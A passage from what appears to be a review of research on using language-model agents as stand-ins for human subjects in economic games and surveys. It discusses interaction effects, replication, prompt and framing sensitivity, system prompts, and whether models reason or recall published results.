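| Hidden | yes | 40% | 40% | 40% |

Hiding the choice lowers the average offer by 25 points when the recipient can't reject it and by 5 points when they can, so the interaction effect is 20 points. A model that always played the selfish type would show no interaction, while one that always played the image-conscious type would show an interaction of 40 points, twice the human effect. Playing only one type could therefore make agents miss some effects and exaggerate others.

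Human players do differ in roughly this way, as the Barcelona cooperation games showed, but none of these studies tested whether a better mixture of agents would restore the missing interaction effects. Personas based on real people may not be enough. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) reports on a study in which "digital twins", agents modelled on particular people, did not yet reproduce those people's views.

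### Interactions also replicate poorly with people

Comparing agents with published results may be unfair, because many of those results don't hold up with new human participants either. In *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015), the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 studies from three psychology journals. Of the effects that were originally significant, 23 of the 49 main or simple effects (47%) were significant again, but only 8 of the 37 interaction effects (22%) were. (A simple effect is the effect of one feature at a single level of another.) A newer project covering several social sciences also found that only about half of published findings held up (Dolan, 2026, *Only about half of social science findings held up when retested*).

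Interactions are harder to measure for a simple statistical reason. Take an experiment with two features, two versions of each, and *n* participants in each of the four conditions. If responses have a standard deviation of σ, the standard errors are:

main effect: σ / √*n*

interaction effect: 2σ / √*n*

The main effect averages two differences between conditions, which reduces the noise, while the interaction subtracts one difference from the other and keeps the noise of both. An interaction as large as the main effect therefore needs four times as many participants for the same precision relative to its size, and an interaction half that size needs sixteen times as many. If researchers publish mainly significant results from small samples, many published interactions will be exaggerated or false.

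On this view, the agents' rate of 46% to 63% for interactions looks good because it is more than twice the human rate. The agents' rates also suggest a smaller relative drop from main effects to interactions, roughly a quarter to a third, compared with a little more than half for people. An agent that fails to reproduce an interaction may even match how people behave if the original result was false.

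But agents can reproduce a published effect for the wrong reason. If they produced a significant interaction 75% of the time, in a random direction and regardless of what people did, they would match 37.5% of the published interactions by chance. In a human replication of an effect that doesn't exist, a standard test would give a significant result in the original direction only 2.5% of the time. The agents' higher rate therefore doesn't show that they predict interactions better than a human replication does. The two sets of studies also differ, since the Open Science Collaboration sampled studies from journals published in 2008.

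The agents' effects look even more exaggerated in light of human replications. The average effect in the Open Science Collaboration's replications was a correlation of 0.197, compared with 0.403 in the original studies. If the studies that Cui and colleagues repeated were inflated by the same factor, agent effects two to three times the published size would be four to six times the true size. Those studies may be more reliable, but replication seldom makes an effect larger.

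A fairer test compares agents with human replications instead of the original papers. Wong and Maier did this with selected findings from Many Labs 2, a large psychology replication project. Of these findings, 52.9% had replicated with people. Agents with personas agreed with the human replications on significance and direction in 37.5% of studies, and agents without personas in 7.7%. For findings that had replicated with people, the rates were 55.6% with personas and 16.7% without. For findings that hadn't, the rates were 14.3% and 0%, which fits the tendency of agents to show effects where people show none.

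These percentages are consistent with a sample of only about 16 studies, so one or two different outcomes would change them considerably. Wong and Maier also didn't report interactions separately. Cui and colleagues' rates can't show how much of the gap between main and interaction effects comes from the agents and how much from unreliable original findings. A better test would include interactions that large human samples have confirmed and some that large samples have failed to find.

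### The order and size of 469 effects

Ashwini Ashokkumar of Harvard and her colleagues published a study in *Nature* in 2026 that avoids some of these problems. It uses 70 survey experiments with 119,330 participants in nationally representative US samples. The original researchers had preregistered the experiments, which means they recorded their plans before collecting data. This makes it harder to search for a significant result afterwards, so the human effects are probably a better benchmark than a selection of published findings.

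Ashokkumar and her colleagues gave GPT-4 descriptions of hypothetical Americans, along with each experiment's messages and questions, and asked it to estimate how those people would answer. They compared the simulated answers between conditions to predict 469 experimental effects. The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as the combined forecasts of a group of people. They remained accurate for experiments that hadn't been published or posted by the time GPT-4's training data ended, so the model wasn't simply recalling the results.

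GPT-4's estimated effects were about twice as large as the real ones, according to a commentary on the study by Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology. The correlation between estimated and real effects can still be high, because doubling every prediction doesn't change it.

Researchers could correct the exaggeration by halving the predictions if it were always exactly twofold. But a constant factor can't produce an effect where none exists. If some of the null results in Cui and colleagues' sample reflect truly absent effects, something else must explain the models' significant results in those cases, and halving them wouldn't make them correct.

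The *Nature* study also tested 606 effects from 15 megastudies, which are very large experiments that compare many treatments at once. The correlations were lower, but still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. Bickley notes that combining the model's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone. The megastudy result is probably more relevant to a researcher choosing between several similar interventions, and it suggests that agents are less reliable for this purpose than the main result implies.

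The study's main findings are about how well the model predicts each treatment's effect, not how two treatments combine. Its closest test of interactions compares demographic groups. The model did broadly well across them but was somewhat more accurate for white and Republican participants. A model that is accurate within each group can still be wrong about the difference between them. Suppose a message changes opinions by 4 points among Democrats and 3 points among Republicans, and a model predicts 3 points for Democrats and 4 for Republicans. Each prediction is off by only one point, but the predicted interaction has the wrong sign.

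## Framing, wording and system prompts

People often choose differently when the payoffs stay the same but the description changes. In the public goods experiment that gave the same game two names, for instance, people gave more in the "Teamwork Game" than in the "Taxation Game". An agent that stands in for a person should respond to such context, ideally about as much as people do. It should ignore prompt changes that carry no information about the situation, such as listing "defect" before "cooperate" or laying out a persona as a table. In practice, agents sometimes fail to respond to the context, and their choices sometimes change sharply with the layout.

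### The status quo

In 1988 William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser asked people to choose one of four ways to split a road-safety budget between safer cars and safer highways. People were more likely to choose a split when the question described it as the current policy. Horton and colleagues reran the experiment with 24 agents on each of five models. Each agent held one of twelve views about the two programmes and either owned a car or did not. Every agent faced all four versions of the question, each with a different split as the current policy.

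Horton and colleagues fitted a model in which the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(*V*), where

*V* = *a* × (share spent on cars) + *b* × (1 if the option is the status quo, otherwise 0)

The coefficient *b* measures the bias. If the four options were otherwise equally attractive, an unbiased agent would choose the status quo 25% of the time.

| Model | Bias (*b*) | Chance of choosing the status quo among four equal options |
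|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.931 | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0.911 | 45% |
| DeepSeek | 0.762 | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.703 | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 0.316 | 31% |

All five models show the bias in the same direction as people. Its size depends on the model, with GPT-4's coefficient about three times GPT-4o's. Horton and colleagues didn't compare the size with the human effect, so it is unclear which of these two models is closer to people.

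### The same payoffs in different stories

To compare the effect of a story with the effect of the payoffs, Lorè and Heydari (2023), in *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models*, combined four games with five stories. They made the games by rearranging the same four payoffs:

| Game | Both cooperate | Defect against a cooperator | Cooperate against a defector | Both defect | Best move for a selfish player |
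|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 10 | 2 | 3 | defect |
| Snowdrift | 5 | 10 | 3 | 2 | the opposite of the other player's |
| Stag hunt | 10 | 5 | 2 | 3 | the same as the other player's |
| Prisoner's delight | 10 | 5 | 3 | 2 | cooperate |

In the five stories, the players were delegates of two countries, two chief executives, two industry leaders choosing an environmental policy, two colleagues competing for promotion, or two friends. Lorè and Heydari ran each of the 20 combinations of story and game 300 times on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Meta's LLaMa-2. They measured how much worse a statistical model predicted the choices when it left out each story or game.

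For GPT-3.5, the average story was about three times as important as the average game. The reverse was true for GPT-4, and for LLaMa-2 the games were only slightly more important. But neither the story nor the game explained much of GPT-3.5's behaviour. It mostly defected, even in the prisoner's delight, where cooperating pays more whatever the other player does. When Lorè and Heydari asked for its reasons in one such game, it treated 2 points as more than 3. In the main experiment, the prompt told the agents to think step by step but to answer with a single letter, so they couldn't write out any reasoning.

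The friends story had the largest effect on GPT-4, which cooperated in all four games, including the prisoner's dilemma. But in the other stories the agent was told to seek profit, promotion or a similar advantage, whereas in the friends story it was told to choose what was best for the friendship. An agent that cooperated may simply have followed that instruction.

Lorè and Heydari regard any effect of the story as a lapse in rationality, because the payoffs are the same. But a researcher who wants agents to resemble people would expect some effect. In a 2004 experiment by Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross, people played the prisoner's dilemma differently depending on whether its name referred to Wall Street or to a community. Lorè and Heydari had no human players, so their results can't show which model responds to the story most like people do.

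### Friends, strangers and random personas

The dictator game offers a better comparison, because many human studies have tested what makes people give more. Ma (2024), in *Can Machines Think Like Humans?*, ran 10,000 trials on each of ten models. Each trial paired a random persona, with an age, sex, education, income, job and one of 16 personality types, with a random version of the game. The recipient was a friend, a stranger, or a stranger whom the dictator would meet afterwards. In some versions the dictator could only give money, and in others the dictator could also take some from the recipient.

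Ma estimated how each of 14 features changed the share given and compared the direction of these effects with human studies. Only 12 features could match, because there was no agreed human result for household income and temperature is a model setting that people don't have. The largest Llama 3.1 model matched the human direction on 10 features, and GPT-4o matched it on only 2.

The agents reproduced the effects of the situation more often than those of the persona. Eight of the ten models gave more to a stranger they would meet, as people do, and seven gave less when they could also take from the recipient. Only four reproduced the human effect of the dictator's sex, one the effect of marriage and none the effect of age. GPT-4o didn't give significantly more to a friend. Ma suggests that developers' efforts to remove stereotypes may have made GPT-4o less responsive to personas, which seems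 plausible for sex and age but wouldn't explain the result for friends.

The scores don't measure the size of the effects, since any statistically significant effect in the right direction counted as a match. Ma also dropped trials in which the agent miscalculated the payoffs, keeping 96% of those from GPT-4o and the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 but only 5% from Qwen2.5-7B. A lack of data may therefore explain some of the smaller models' missing effects, but it doesn't explain GPT-4o's failures.

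Most models usually gave either nothing or half. The results were similar when Ma asked agents to predict what a person with the given profile would do rather than to play that person. Ma concludes that giving a model a human identity doesn't make it behave like a human.

### Agents from small-scale societies

González Bonorino, Capra and Pantoja, in *LLMs Can Model Non-WEIRD Populations*, gave their agents much richer personas. "WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic, which describes most people in behavioural experiments. They built "synthetic cultural agents" for six small-scale societies. A program searched the web for material on each society, and Claude 3 Opus turned the most relevant passages into a profile of its customs, economy and values. GPT-3.5 played a representative member of the society. It answered yes or no 100 times to each offer from 0%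 to 100% of a day's wage, in steps of ten percentage points.

The table compares the agents' ultimatum games with the field results that González Bonorino and colleagues collected. The agents' most common offer is the one they most often agreed to make. Their rejection rate covers offers of 10% to 30%, while the human rate covers all offers.

| Society | Most common offer, people | Most common offer, agents | Offers rejected, people | Low offers rejected, agents |
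|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadza (Tanzania) | 30% | 60% | 24% | 77% |
| Machiguenga (Peru) | 15% | 60% | 5% | 54% |
| Tsimané (Bolivia) | 25% | 60% and 70% | 0% | 68% |
| Orma (Kenya) | 30% | 60% | 4% | 72% |
| Aché (Paraguay) | 50% | 60% | 0% | 73% |
| Yanomami (Brazil and Venezuela) | no data | 50% and 60% | no data | 91% |

González Bonorino and colleagues describe the agents as qualitatively similar to people. Among the five societies with field data, the Hadza have the highest rejection rate in both columns. But the Aché agents rejected low offers almost as often as the Hadza agents, although the Aché people rejected nothing. The paper also reports that Hadza agents rejected significantly more low offers than Tsimané agents, but its test of that pair gives a *p*-value of 0.21, which is not significant. GPT-3.5 without any profile rejected almost every offer of half or less, so the high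 rejection rates probably come from the model or the yes-or-no questions, not from the cultures.

In the dictator game, the Hadza agents most often agreed to give nothing, which fits the field data, where the most common gift is between 0% and 10%. The Orma and Tsimané agents also most often agreed to give nothing, but real Orma and Tsimané dictators most often give half. The agents rarely agreed to any division. The Orma agents, for example, accepted an equal split 4 times in 100. A real dictator must choose a division, so a series of refusals doesn't predict how much the agent would give.

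González Bonorino and colleagues know of no such experiments with the Yanomami, and there are no dictator game results for the Machiguenga or Aché. As dictators, the Yanomami agents agreed to only 4 of 1,100 proposed splits. González Bonorino and colleagues speculate that the Yanomami might avoid dividing money with a stranger because exchange creates lasting obligations among them. This hypothesis is testable, but the agents' record with the other societies gives little reason to trust their results here. The profiles also rely on sources such as Wikipedia and *National Geographic*, which mostly describe these societies from outside. As a stronger test, González Bonorino and colleagues propose that future work run the agents before anyone runs the field experiment.

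### Changes that should make no difference

Bin Tareaf changed one feature of the prompt at a time in SILICA, testing form and content separately. The changes of form included swapping the order of the two actions, writing the persona as bullet points or a table, retelling earlier rounds as a story, and giving the players names instead of letters. The changes of content included a selfish or helpful persona, moral labels for the actions, a larger group, and an instruction to reason step by step.

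Changes of content significantly shifted behaviour in 56 of 111 comparisons (50%), and changes of form did so in 8 of 71 (11%). Many of the content shifts are reasonable, such as a selfish persona ending all cooperation in Gemma2-9B and Qwen3-8B. But SILICA has human benchmarks only for the standard version of each game, so it is unknown how many of the 56 shifts people would also show. They may well not show the 99-point drop that occurred when Qwen3-8B reasoned step by step.

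Some of the eight failures of form were very large. Swapping the order of the two actions lowered cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma by 58 points in Qwen3-14B and by 40 points in Llama3.1-8B. Presenting the persona as a table raised Qwen2.5-7B's contributions to the public good by 21% of the endowment. The same change stopped Phi3-mini from agreeing on names in a coordination game, where it had previously succeeded in 90% of runs.

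Failures like these can produce a false match with people. Qwen3-14B cooperated 85% of the time when the actions were listed in the standard order, which implies about 27% when the order was reversed. The second rate is within the human range of 20% to 50%, so a researcher who happened to use the reversed order would have reported a successful replication.

The 11% failure rate is more of a problem because researchers don't know in advance which changes will matter. The same swap can greatly change one model's behavior and leave another's unchanged. Every prompt also involves several arbitrary choices of form. If there were five, each with an independent 8-in-71 chance of shifting the result, the chance that at least one did so would be 1 − (63/71)⁵, or about 45%. This calculation assumes independence, but it illustrates how small risks from individual choices can add up to a large risk for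 the whole experiment.

Arbitrary details can also suggest the wrong explanation for a result. In SILICA's naming game, agents earn points by proposing the same name. When all the agents saw the names in the same order, several models agreed from the first interactions, and Bin Tareaf initially concluded that they didn't need to negotiate. When each agent saw its own shuffled list, most models still reached agreement but took 1.5 to 2.5 times as long.

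Some results do hold when the question is reworded. Horton and colleagues asked GPT-4 to write ten versions of the survey about snow shovel prices, designed to change people's answers. Left-leaning agents still never rated a price rise as fairer than right-leaning agents did. Translating the question into ten languages had more effect. "Liberal" agents then found the price rises fairer than "moderate" agents did, possibly because "liberal" means something different outside English-speaking countries.

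SILICA covers only small models. Larger models may be less sensitive to form, but tests of commercial models in the dictator game show that it still affects them.

### System prompts and small changes of wording

A system prompt gives a model standing instructions before the experiment's own text. Companies write long ones for their chatbots, covering topics like tone and the model's knowledge cutoff date. A researcher who runs an experiment through a chatbot's website therefore also uses the company's system prompt, often without seeing it.

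In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) tested eight system prompts in a $10 dictator game. One was empty, three were very short, such as "You are a helpful assistant", and four came from the chatbots DeepSeek, Claude, Grok and Gemini. They wrote ten neutral versions of the game's instructions and ran each one ten times, which gave up to 100 answers for each system prompt on each of eight models.

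The short prompts made little difference, except to Mistral's Mixtral model. DeepSeek's system prompt made DeepSeek, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3 noticeably more generous. Grok's had the same effect on the last three, while Claude's made no significant difference to any model. The paper also lists Llama among the models that system prompts did not significantly change, which is hard to reconcile with these results. It plots the answers but gives no averages, so the size of the shifts is uncertain. Whatever the system prompt, most models usually gave half, and many of the exceptions gave more than half.

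Gemini also gave away far more when the prompt called the currency "BTC" than when it used "Bitcoin", although the two mean the same thing. It became more generous as the amount grew, whereas people tend to give a smaller share of larger amounts. DeepSeek and Claude stayed close to an equal split across all the amounts and units. This stability is useful for researchers who want repeatable answers, but it means that the two models did not reproduce the human response to larger stakes.

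### What to vary and disclose

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, propose eight rules, which they call tactics, for running economic experiments on language models:

1. Use the model's default temperature and fix the random seed, which makes the random draws repeatable.
2. Don't assign a persona unless the research question requires one.
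3. Choose the number of runs with the same power calculations as in human experiments.
4. Describe payment as one would to human subjects.
5. Include examples and comprehension questions, especially for complex tasks.
6. Ask multiple questions one at a time, keeping the earlier conversation in the prompt.
7. Let the agent give its own number instead of choosing from a list.
8. Report the share of invalid answers.

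Wang and colleagues tested several prompt changes on GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each model made five decisions, including how much to give as a dictator and the lowest ultimatum offer to accept. Asking models to pick from a list of 21 options instead of naming any number significantly changed the answers in 11 of the 20 combinations of model and decision (55%). Adding a persona changed the answers in 35.7% of comparisons. Occupations had an effect more often than sex, age, education and ethnicity, and ultimatum responders' decisions were the most sensitive.

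Asking many questions in one prompt made some models' choices less consistent. Wang and colleagues had agents divide points with another player 25 times at different exchange rates, and scored how well the choices fitted any single stable preference, with 1 as a perfect fit. When all 25 questions came in one prompt, Llama's score fell from 0.968 to 0.756 and Qwen's from 0.994 to 0.889. The scores of GPT-4o and DeepSeek barely changed.

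The advice on temperature is less convincing. Wang and colleagues found that temperature didn't affect how consistent the choices were, but Ma found that it significantly changed giving in four of eleven models, raising it in two and lowering it in two. That count includes the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, which Ma added as a check. Default temperatures also differ, from 0.3 for DeepSeek to 1 for GPT-4o, so a researcher who compares models at their default settings may partly be comparing temperatures.

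Following one good procedure makes studies easier to compare, but it can't show whether a result depends on that procedure. For this, researchers need to vary the order of the options, the wording, the answer format and the system prompt. More runs of the same prompt don't help, as a simple formula shows. Suppose a researcher tries *W* wordings with *R* runs each, the wordings differ in their average result with standard deviation σ_w, and runs of the same wording differ with standard deviation σ_r. The standard error of the overall average is then:

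√(σ_w²/*W* + σ_r²/(*W* × *R*))

When σ_w is 10 points and σ_r is 5, a hundred runs of one wording leave an error of about 10 points. Einwiller and colleagues instead used ten runs of each of ten wordings, which reduces the error to 3.2 points with the same number of runs. Researchers should also report the results for each wording. For Qwen3-14B, averaging over the two orders of the actions would give 56% cooperation, which doesn't describe its behaviour in either order.

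Readers need the complete prompts (including any system prompt), the exact model version, the temperature, the rules for turning replies into choices, and the number of replies the researcher discarded. Only four of the twelve published studies that Wang and colleagues reviewed reported that number. Leaving it out can hide a serious problem. In Ma's study, Qwen2.5-7B produced a usable answer only 5% of the time, and such a model may behave quite differently in the other 95%.

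## Whether agents work out the game or recall published results

Textbooks, journal articles and websites in language models' training data repeatedly describe most of these games and how people play them. An agent that offers 40% in the ultimatum game may have taken into account what the other player would accept, or it may be repeating a figure from its training data. The second case, called memorisation, makes a match with human data much less useful, because the main reason to use agents is to learn about experiments that nobody has run yet.

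Horton and colleagues explain the difference with two students taking an exam in game theory. The weaker student has memorised that both players defect in the prisoner's dilemma, and gives that answer even when the exam changes the payoffs. The better student also relies on memory, but has memorised what an equilibrium is, and so can find it in a new game.

Training on a study also doesn't guarantee that a model will reproduce it. Charness and Rabin's paper was almost certainly in the training data of the default agents that failed to match its results. Horton and colleagues count this as evidence that models don't just repeat what they have read. That seems right for those games, but it may not hold for more famous ones. Far more texts report that people offer 40% to 50% in the ultimatum game than report the percentages for a game labelled Barc2, so a model could easily have memorised only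 the first result.

### The 11–20 game

Researchers can reduce the risk of memorisation by using a less famous game, such as the 11–20 money request game, which Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein introduced in 2012 to measure level-k reasoning. Two players each request a whole number of shekels between 11 and 20, and each receives the amount they request. A player who requests exactly one shekel less than the other also gets a bonus of 20 shekels. The game has little to do with fairness, but it tests whether a player anticipates what the other will do, as a proposer in the ultimatum game must.

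A level-0 player ignores the other player and requests 20. A level-1 player expects the other to request 20, so they request 19 and earn 39 if they are right (19 plus the bonus of 20). A level-2 player expects 19 and requests 18, and a level-3 player expects 18 and requests 17. Each further level gives up one more guaranteed shekel for a chance at the bonus.

This reasoning never settles on one number, because nobody can request 10, so the best reply to 11 is 20 and the chain starts again. *General Social Agents* (2025) points out that the game has no equilibrium in which each player always makes the same request. In equilibrium, players choose at random, with probabilities that make every request they use equally profitable. A request for 20 always earns 20. A request for 19 earns 19 plus 20 times the probability that the other player requests 20, so the two are equally good when that probability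 is 5%. The same calculation gives 10% for 19, 15% for 18, 20% for 17 and 25% for 16, which leaves 25% for 15.

Arad and Rubinstein's 108 players most often requested 17, but the equilibrium puts the most weight on 15 and 16. An agent that had worked out the equilibrium would therefore play differently from one that played like people.

### Eight models from early 2024

Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024), in *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, ran the game on eight models between February and April 2024, with 1,000 separate sessions each. The models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5, two versions of Claude 3 and four versions of Llama. The more advanced ones mostly requested 19 or 20, and GPT-4 requested 19 almost every time. The exception was GPT-3.5, whose requests varied even more than people's and averaged about 15.5. None of the models matched the human distribution.

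These models are long out of date, but the study is still a useful example of how to check for a real response to the game. Arad and Rubinstein also designed a version in which every request from 11 to 19 pays 17 before any bonus, so going lower within that range costs nothing extra. People's choices didn't change significantly in this version, while those of GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Sonnet changed markedly. GPT-4 still requested 19. Its stated reason for this choice in the original game was to limit its losses, but it didn't go lower when doing so cost nothing.

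GPT-4 also reasoned less deeply in Chinese than in English, and telling GPT-3.5 to play as a rational player or as a human made its requests less varied and less like people's. When Gao and colleagues repeated the experiment in October 2024, Claude 3 Sonnet's average request had fallen from 19.99 to 19.03. They recommend rerunning such experiments over time, because companies may update a model without announcing it.

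Most attempts to make the agents more human-like failed. Gao and colleagues asked them to think step by step, to take a deep breath, and to treat the task as very important to the researcher's career. They also gave the agents the demographic details of 143 Americans whose answers they had collected, but the agents' requests did not become more varied. When the prompt included three worked examples, the agents mostly copied the numbers in them, whether those were 18 to 20 or 11 to 13.

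Gao and colleagues gave GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 access to Arad and Rubinstein's paper. The agents' requests moved closer to the human ones but still differed significantly from the paper's results. This is stronger evidence than the Charness–Rabin case that an agent can have access to a published result and not reproduce it. Only a version of GPT-4o further trained on the original players' choices made requests that did not differ significantly from theirs, and Gao and colleagues think it was just copying the data.

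### What models can recite

Gao and colleagues also tested directly for memorisation. They asked each model 100 times for the instructions to the 11–20 game and to the better-known beauty contest game, in which the winner is the player who picks the number closest to two-thirds of the average. The models gave the beauty contest's instructions correctly 75% to 100% of the time. For the 11–20 game, the best model was correct 2.9% of the time and the others were never correct.

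Other researchers had found that models reason at least as deeply as people in the beauty contest. Gao and colleagues suggest that those results may come from memorised text, since the models did much worse in the 11–20 game, which they couldn't recite. This is plausible, but the test is weak because a model can know a game's rules without knowing what people choose in it, and may have read about a game it can't recite. The games also differ in structure, since repeated reasoning leads towards a single answer, zero, in the beauty contest but cycles between answers in the 11–20 game.

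Reasoning ability probably explains part of the difference. *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Kader and Lee, 2024) tested three standard and three reasoning models on both games and a third guessing game. The reasoning models generally thought more steps ahead than the standard ones, and often at least as many as people do. However, an agent that thinks more steps ahead than people also fails to replicate the human result.

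Bin Tareaf's SILICA benchmark provides more recent results for the 11–20 game. Bin Tareaf measured the Wasserstein distance between each model's requests and those of Arad and Rubinstein's players, then divided it by 9, the width of the scale. Multiplying by 9 gives the distance in shekels.

| Model | Distance from people | In shekels |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.637 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.576 | 5.2 |
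| Qwen3-14B | 0.218 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.062 | 0.6 |
| Seven other models | 0.166 to 0.305 | 1.5 to 2.7 |

Qwen3-32B matched the human distribution more closely here than any model did elsewhere in SILICA. A larger model could do better because it reasons better or because it remembers more. Bin Tareaf also asked the models to name each game from its instructions, and found that their success didn't predict how they played. This counts against the simplest form of the memory explanation, although text about a game can influence a model that can't name it. Qwen3-32B's match was also sensitive to the prompt. The share of its requests that fell on 17 varied by 44 percentage points when Bin Tareaf changed the prompt's content, though with only two runs per change.

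### When rejecting an offer pays

A better test changes the payoffs so that memory and calculation lead to different choices. In SILICA's altered ultimatum game, the players divide 100 points, and a responder who rejects an offer receives 40 points instead of nothing. A responder who only wants points should reject any offer below 40. A responder who repeats the usual human pattern should reject offers below about a third of the points, which is also the Fehr–Schmidt threshold when *a* = 1.

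| Offer | Responder who wants points | Responder with a remembered threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | rejects | rejects |
| 37 | rejects | accepts |
| 45 | accepts | accepts |

Only offers between about 30 and 40 separate the two explanations. In Bin Tareaf's original design, the same model played both proposer and responder, so each model responded only to its own offers. Seven of the nine models in this comparison never made an offer in that range. If a model always offers half, for example, its acceptances fit both explanations equally well.

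When most offers are low, an overall rejection rate isn't enough to tell a model that follows the payoffs from one that rejects everything. Bin Tareaf therefore gave every responder the same offers (10, 20, 25, 30, 33, 37, 40, 45 and 50), with 20 games at each. Each model played the full set twice, once with the standard payoffs and once with 40 points for rejecting.

Only one of the twelve models put its threshold in the right place, by Bin Tareaf's count. This was R1-7B, the only reasoning model in the group, which rejected offers of 10 to 37 in more than 95% of games and accepted offers of 40 and above. Five others had thresholds that changed with the payoffs:

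| Model | Threshold when rejecting pays nothing | Threshold when rejecting pays 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 25 | 33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33 | 40 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 33 | 10 |
| Mistral-7B | 50 | 45 |
| Qwen3-32B | none | 30 |

Bin Tareaf treats Qwen2.5-7B as having moved only part of the way. This seems harsh, because accepting an offer of exactly 40 pays the same as rejecting it. The count could arguably be two in twelve instead of one.

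Qwen3-32B is Bin Tareaf's clearest case of a memorised threshold. With the altered payoffs, it rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, which left it 7 and 3 points worse off than if it had rejected them. This threshold is close to the human one, but the human threshold comes from the standard game, and memory doesn't explain why Qwen3-32B didn't show it there. The model may instead have worked out that rejecting had become worthwhile but misjudged which offers to reject.

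Most of the other failures don't look like recall either. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer under both sets of payoffs, even taking 10 points when it could have had 40, so it was following neither the payoffs nor the published results. Phi3-mini and Llama3.1-8B rejected offers too inconsistently to have a threshold in the altered game, and the remaining three models didn't change their thresholds.

SILICA's altered prisoner's dilemma is better evidence that agents follow a learned script. In this version, cooperating earns an agent more whatever its partner does. Qwen3-32B always cooperated in the first nine rounds but defected in 32% of final rounds. People often defect in the last round of the standard game, but here an agent gains nothing by it. Three of the ten models with enough data showed this last-round defection.

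R1-7B's threshold shows that it responded to the payoffs, but we can't tell whether it responded as a person would, because no people have played SILICA's altered games. People turn down free money in the standard ultimatum game, and they might well hold out for more than 40 points in the altered one.

### Rewording the question

Horton and colleagues tested for memorisation in their snow shovel survey by changing the wording instead of the payoffs. They worried that GPT-4 might know both the 1986 study and other texts that link political labels to views about prices. Besides the translations and the versions designed to change the answers, they had GPT-4 write ten ordinary variations with a different product, place or event. For example, a bakery raises the price of bread the morning before a major holiday, a shop charges more for sunscreen before a heatwave, or a bookstore raises the price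 of novels after the author announces a signing.

Each of the three sets produced 2,400 answers. The ordinary variations gave nearly the same political pattern as the versions designed to change the answers. The effect of price was also similar across the original and all three new sets, with each extra dollar lowering the rating by 0.004 to 0.009 points on the four-point scale.

GPT-4 was therefore not relying on the exact wording of the snow shovel question. It also couldn't have copied the political pattern from the 1986 study, which didn't report respondents' politics. But rewording can't rule out the second worry, that the model has a general association between left-wing views and disapproval of price rises. In the exam example, GPT-4 would be a good student if that association is accurate and a poor one if it is a stereotype. GPT-4 also wrote the versions meant to change the answers,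 so they were only as difficult as it could make them. People looking for a case where the pattern fails might have found one.

### The reasons models give

Araujo and Uhlig considered whether models operate in a "parrot mode", copying responses from the experimental literature. They concluded that this plays little or no role, based on the reasons the models gave for their offers in the ultimatum game. Besides the risk of rejection, these reasons often included uncertainty about the responder's needs or minimum acceptable offer.

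Some of the reasons do contain textbook material. The models that kept nearly everything usually worked backwards from the responder's decision, as game theory courses teach. GPT-5 mini, for instance, argued that a rational responder should accept any positive amount. Other models called the game zero-sum, which it isn't, since a rejection leaves both players worse off, or recommended tit-for-tat, though the game has only one round. These models seem to have remembered the terms of game theory without being able to apply them reliably.

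Araujo and Uhlig themselves warn against relying on stated reasons, since a model that had absorbed the figure of 40% from its training text could explain its offer without mentioning an experiment. The offers are better evidence. If the six models had simply memorised the human result, they should all have offered 40% to 50%, but their average offers ranged from 7.5% to 68%. The low offers could still be memorised, since the textbook solution is to offer almost nothing, but it is much harder to think of a published result that would lead a model to give away two-thirds of the money.

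### Forecasting results from after the training cutoff

A model can't have memorised a result that didn't exist when its training ended. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) therefore tested six models on economic studies whose results first appeared in 2026, after each model's cutoff date. The models forecast the effects from the studies' preregistered plans, without internet access. The main sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers.

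The newest model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, answered 862 questions from 21 papers released since May 2026. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations. On a test where scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, that would be an error of about one point. Errors this small are partly due to small effects, so Vivalt compared the forecasts with two simple rules:

| Method | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
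| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.035 |
| Always predict no effect | 0.040 |

Astra's forecasts were also about the right size on average. A line fitted through the forecasts and the results had a slope of 0.86, where 1 would be ideal. By contrast, GPT-4's simulated survey answers had produced effects about twice as large as the real ones. The models judged their own uncertainty fairly well. Five of the six gave 80% ranges that contained the result 75% to 83% of the time.

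Results can leak out before a paper does, for example in a talk or on an author's website. Vivalt searched for such early disclosures and excluded the affected papers. Vivalt also asked the models whether they remembered any of the results. They reported recalling none from the papers that Vivalt kept but some from the excluded papers, which suggests that the question can catch at least some memorisation. Vivalt also removed the papers that each model had forecast best, where leaked results would be most likely. Every model still beat the average of the other papers, even after about half of the papers were removed.

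These results are strong evidence that models can apply what they have learned about people to studies they haven't seen. They are less informative about agents, because forecasting an experiment is a different task from taking part in one. A forecaster reads the whole plan, including the conditions the researchers will compare, and estimates the average difference between groups, while a subject sees only one condition and makes a single choice. A model might correctly forecast that responders will reject 16% of offers and still accept every offer when it plays the game.

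A forecaster can reasonably recall similar past studies and adjust their results to the new case. But if an agent does the same, its choices no longer come from the preferences or persona in the prompt, and a researcher who changes the prompt may learn little about how people with those preferences would behave. A forecast of an average also doesn't show how individual choices vary or how players react to one another over several rounds.

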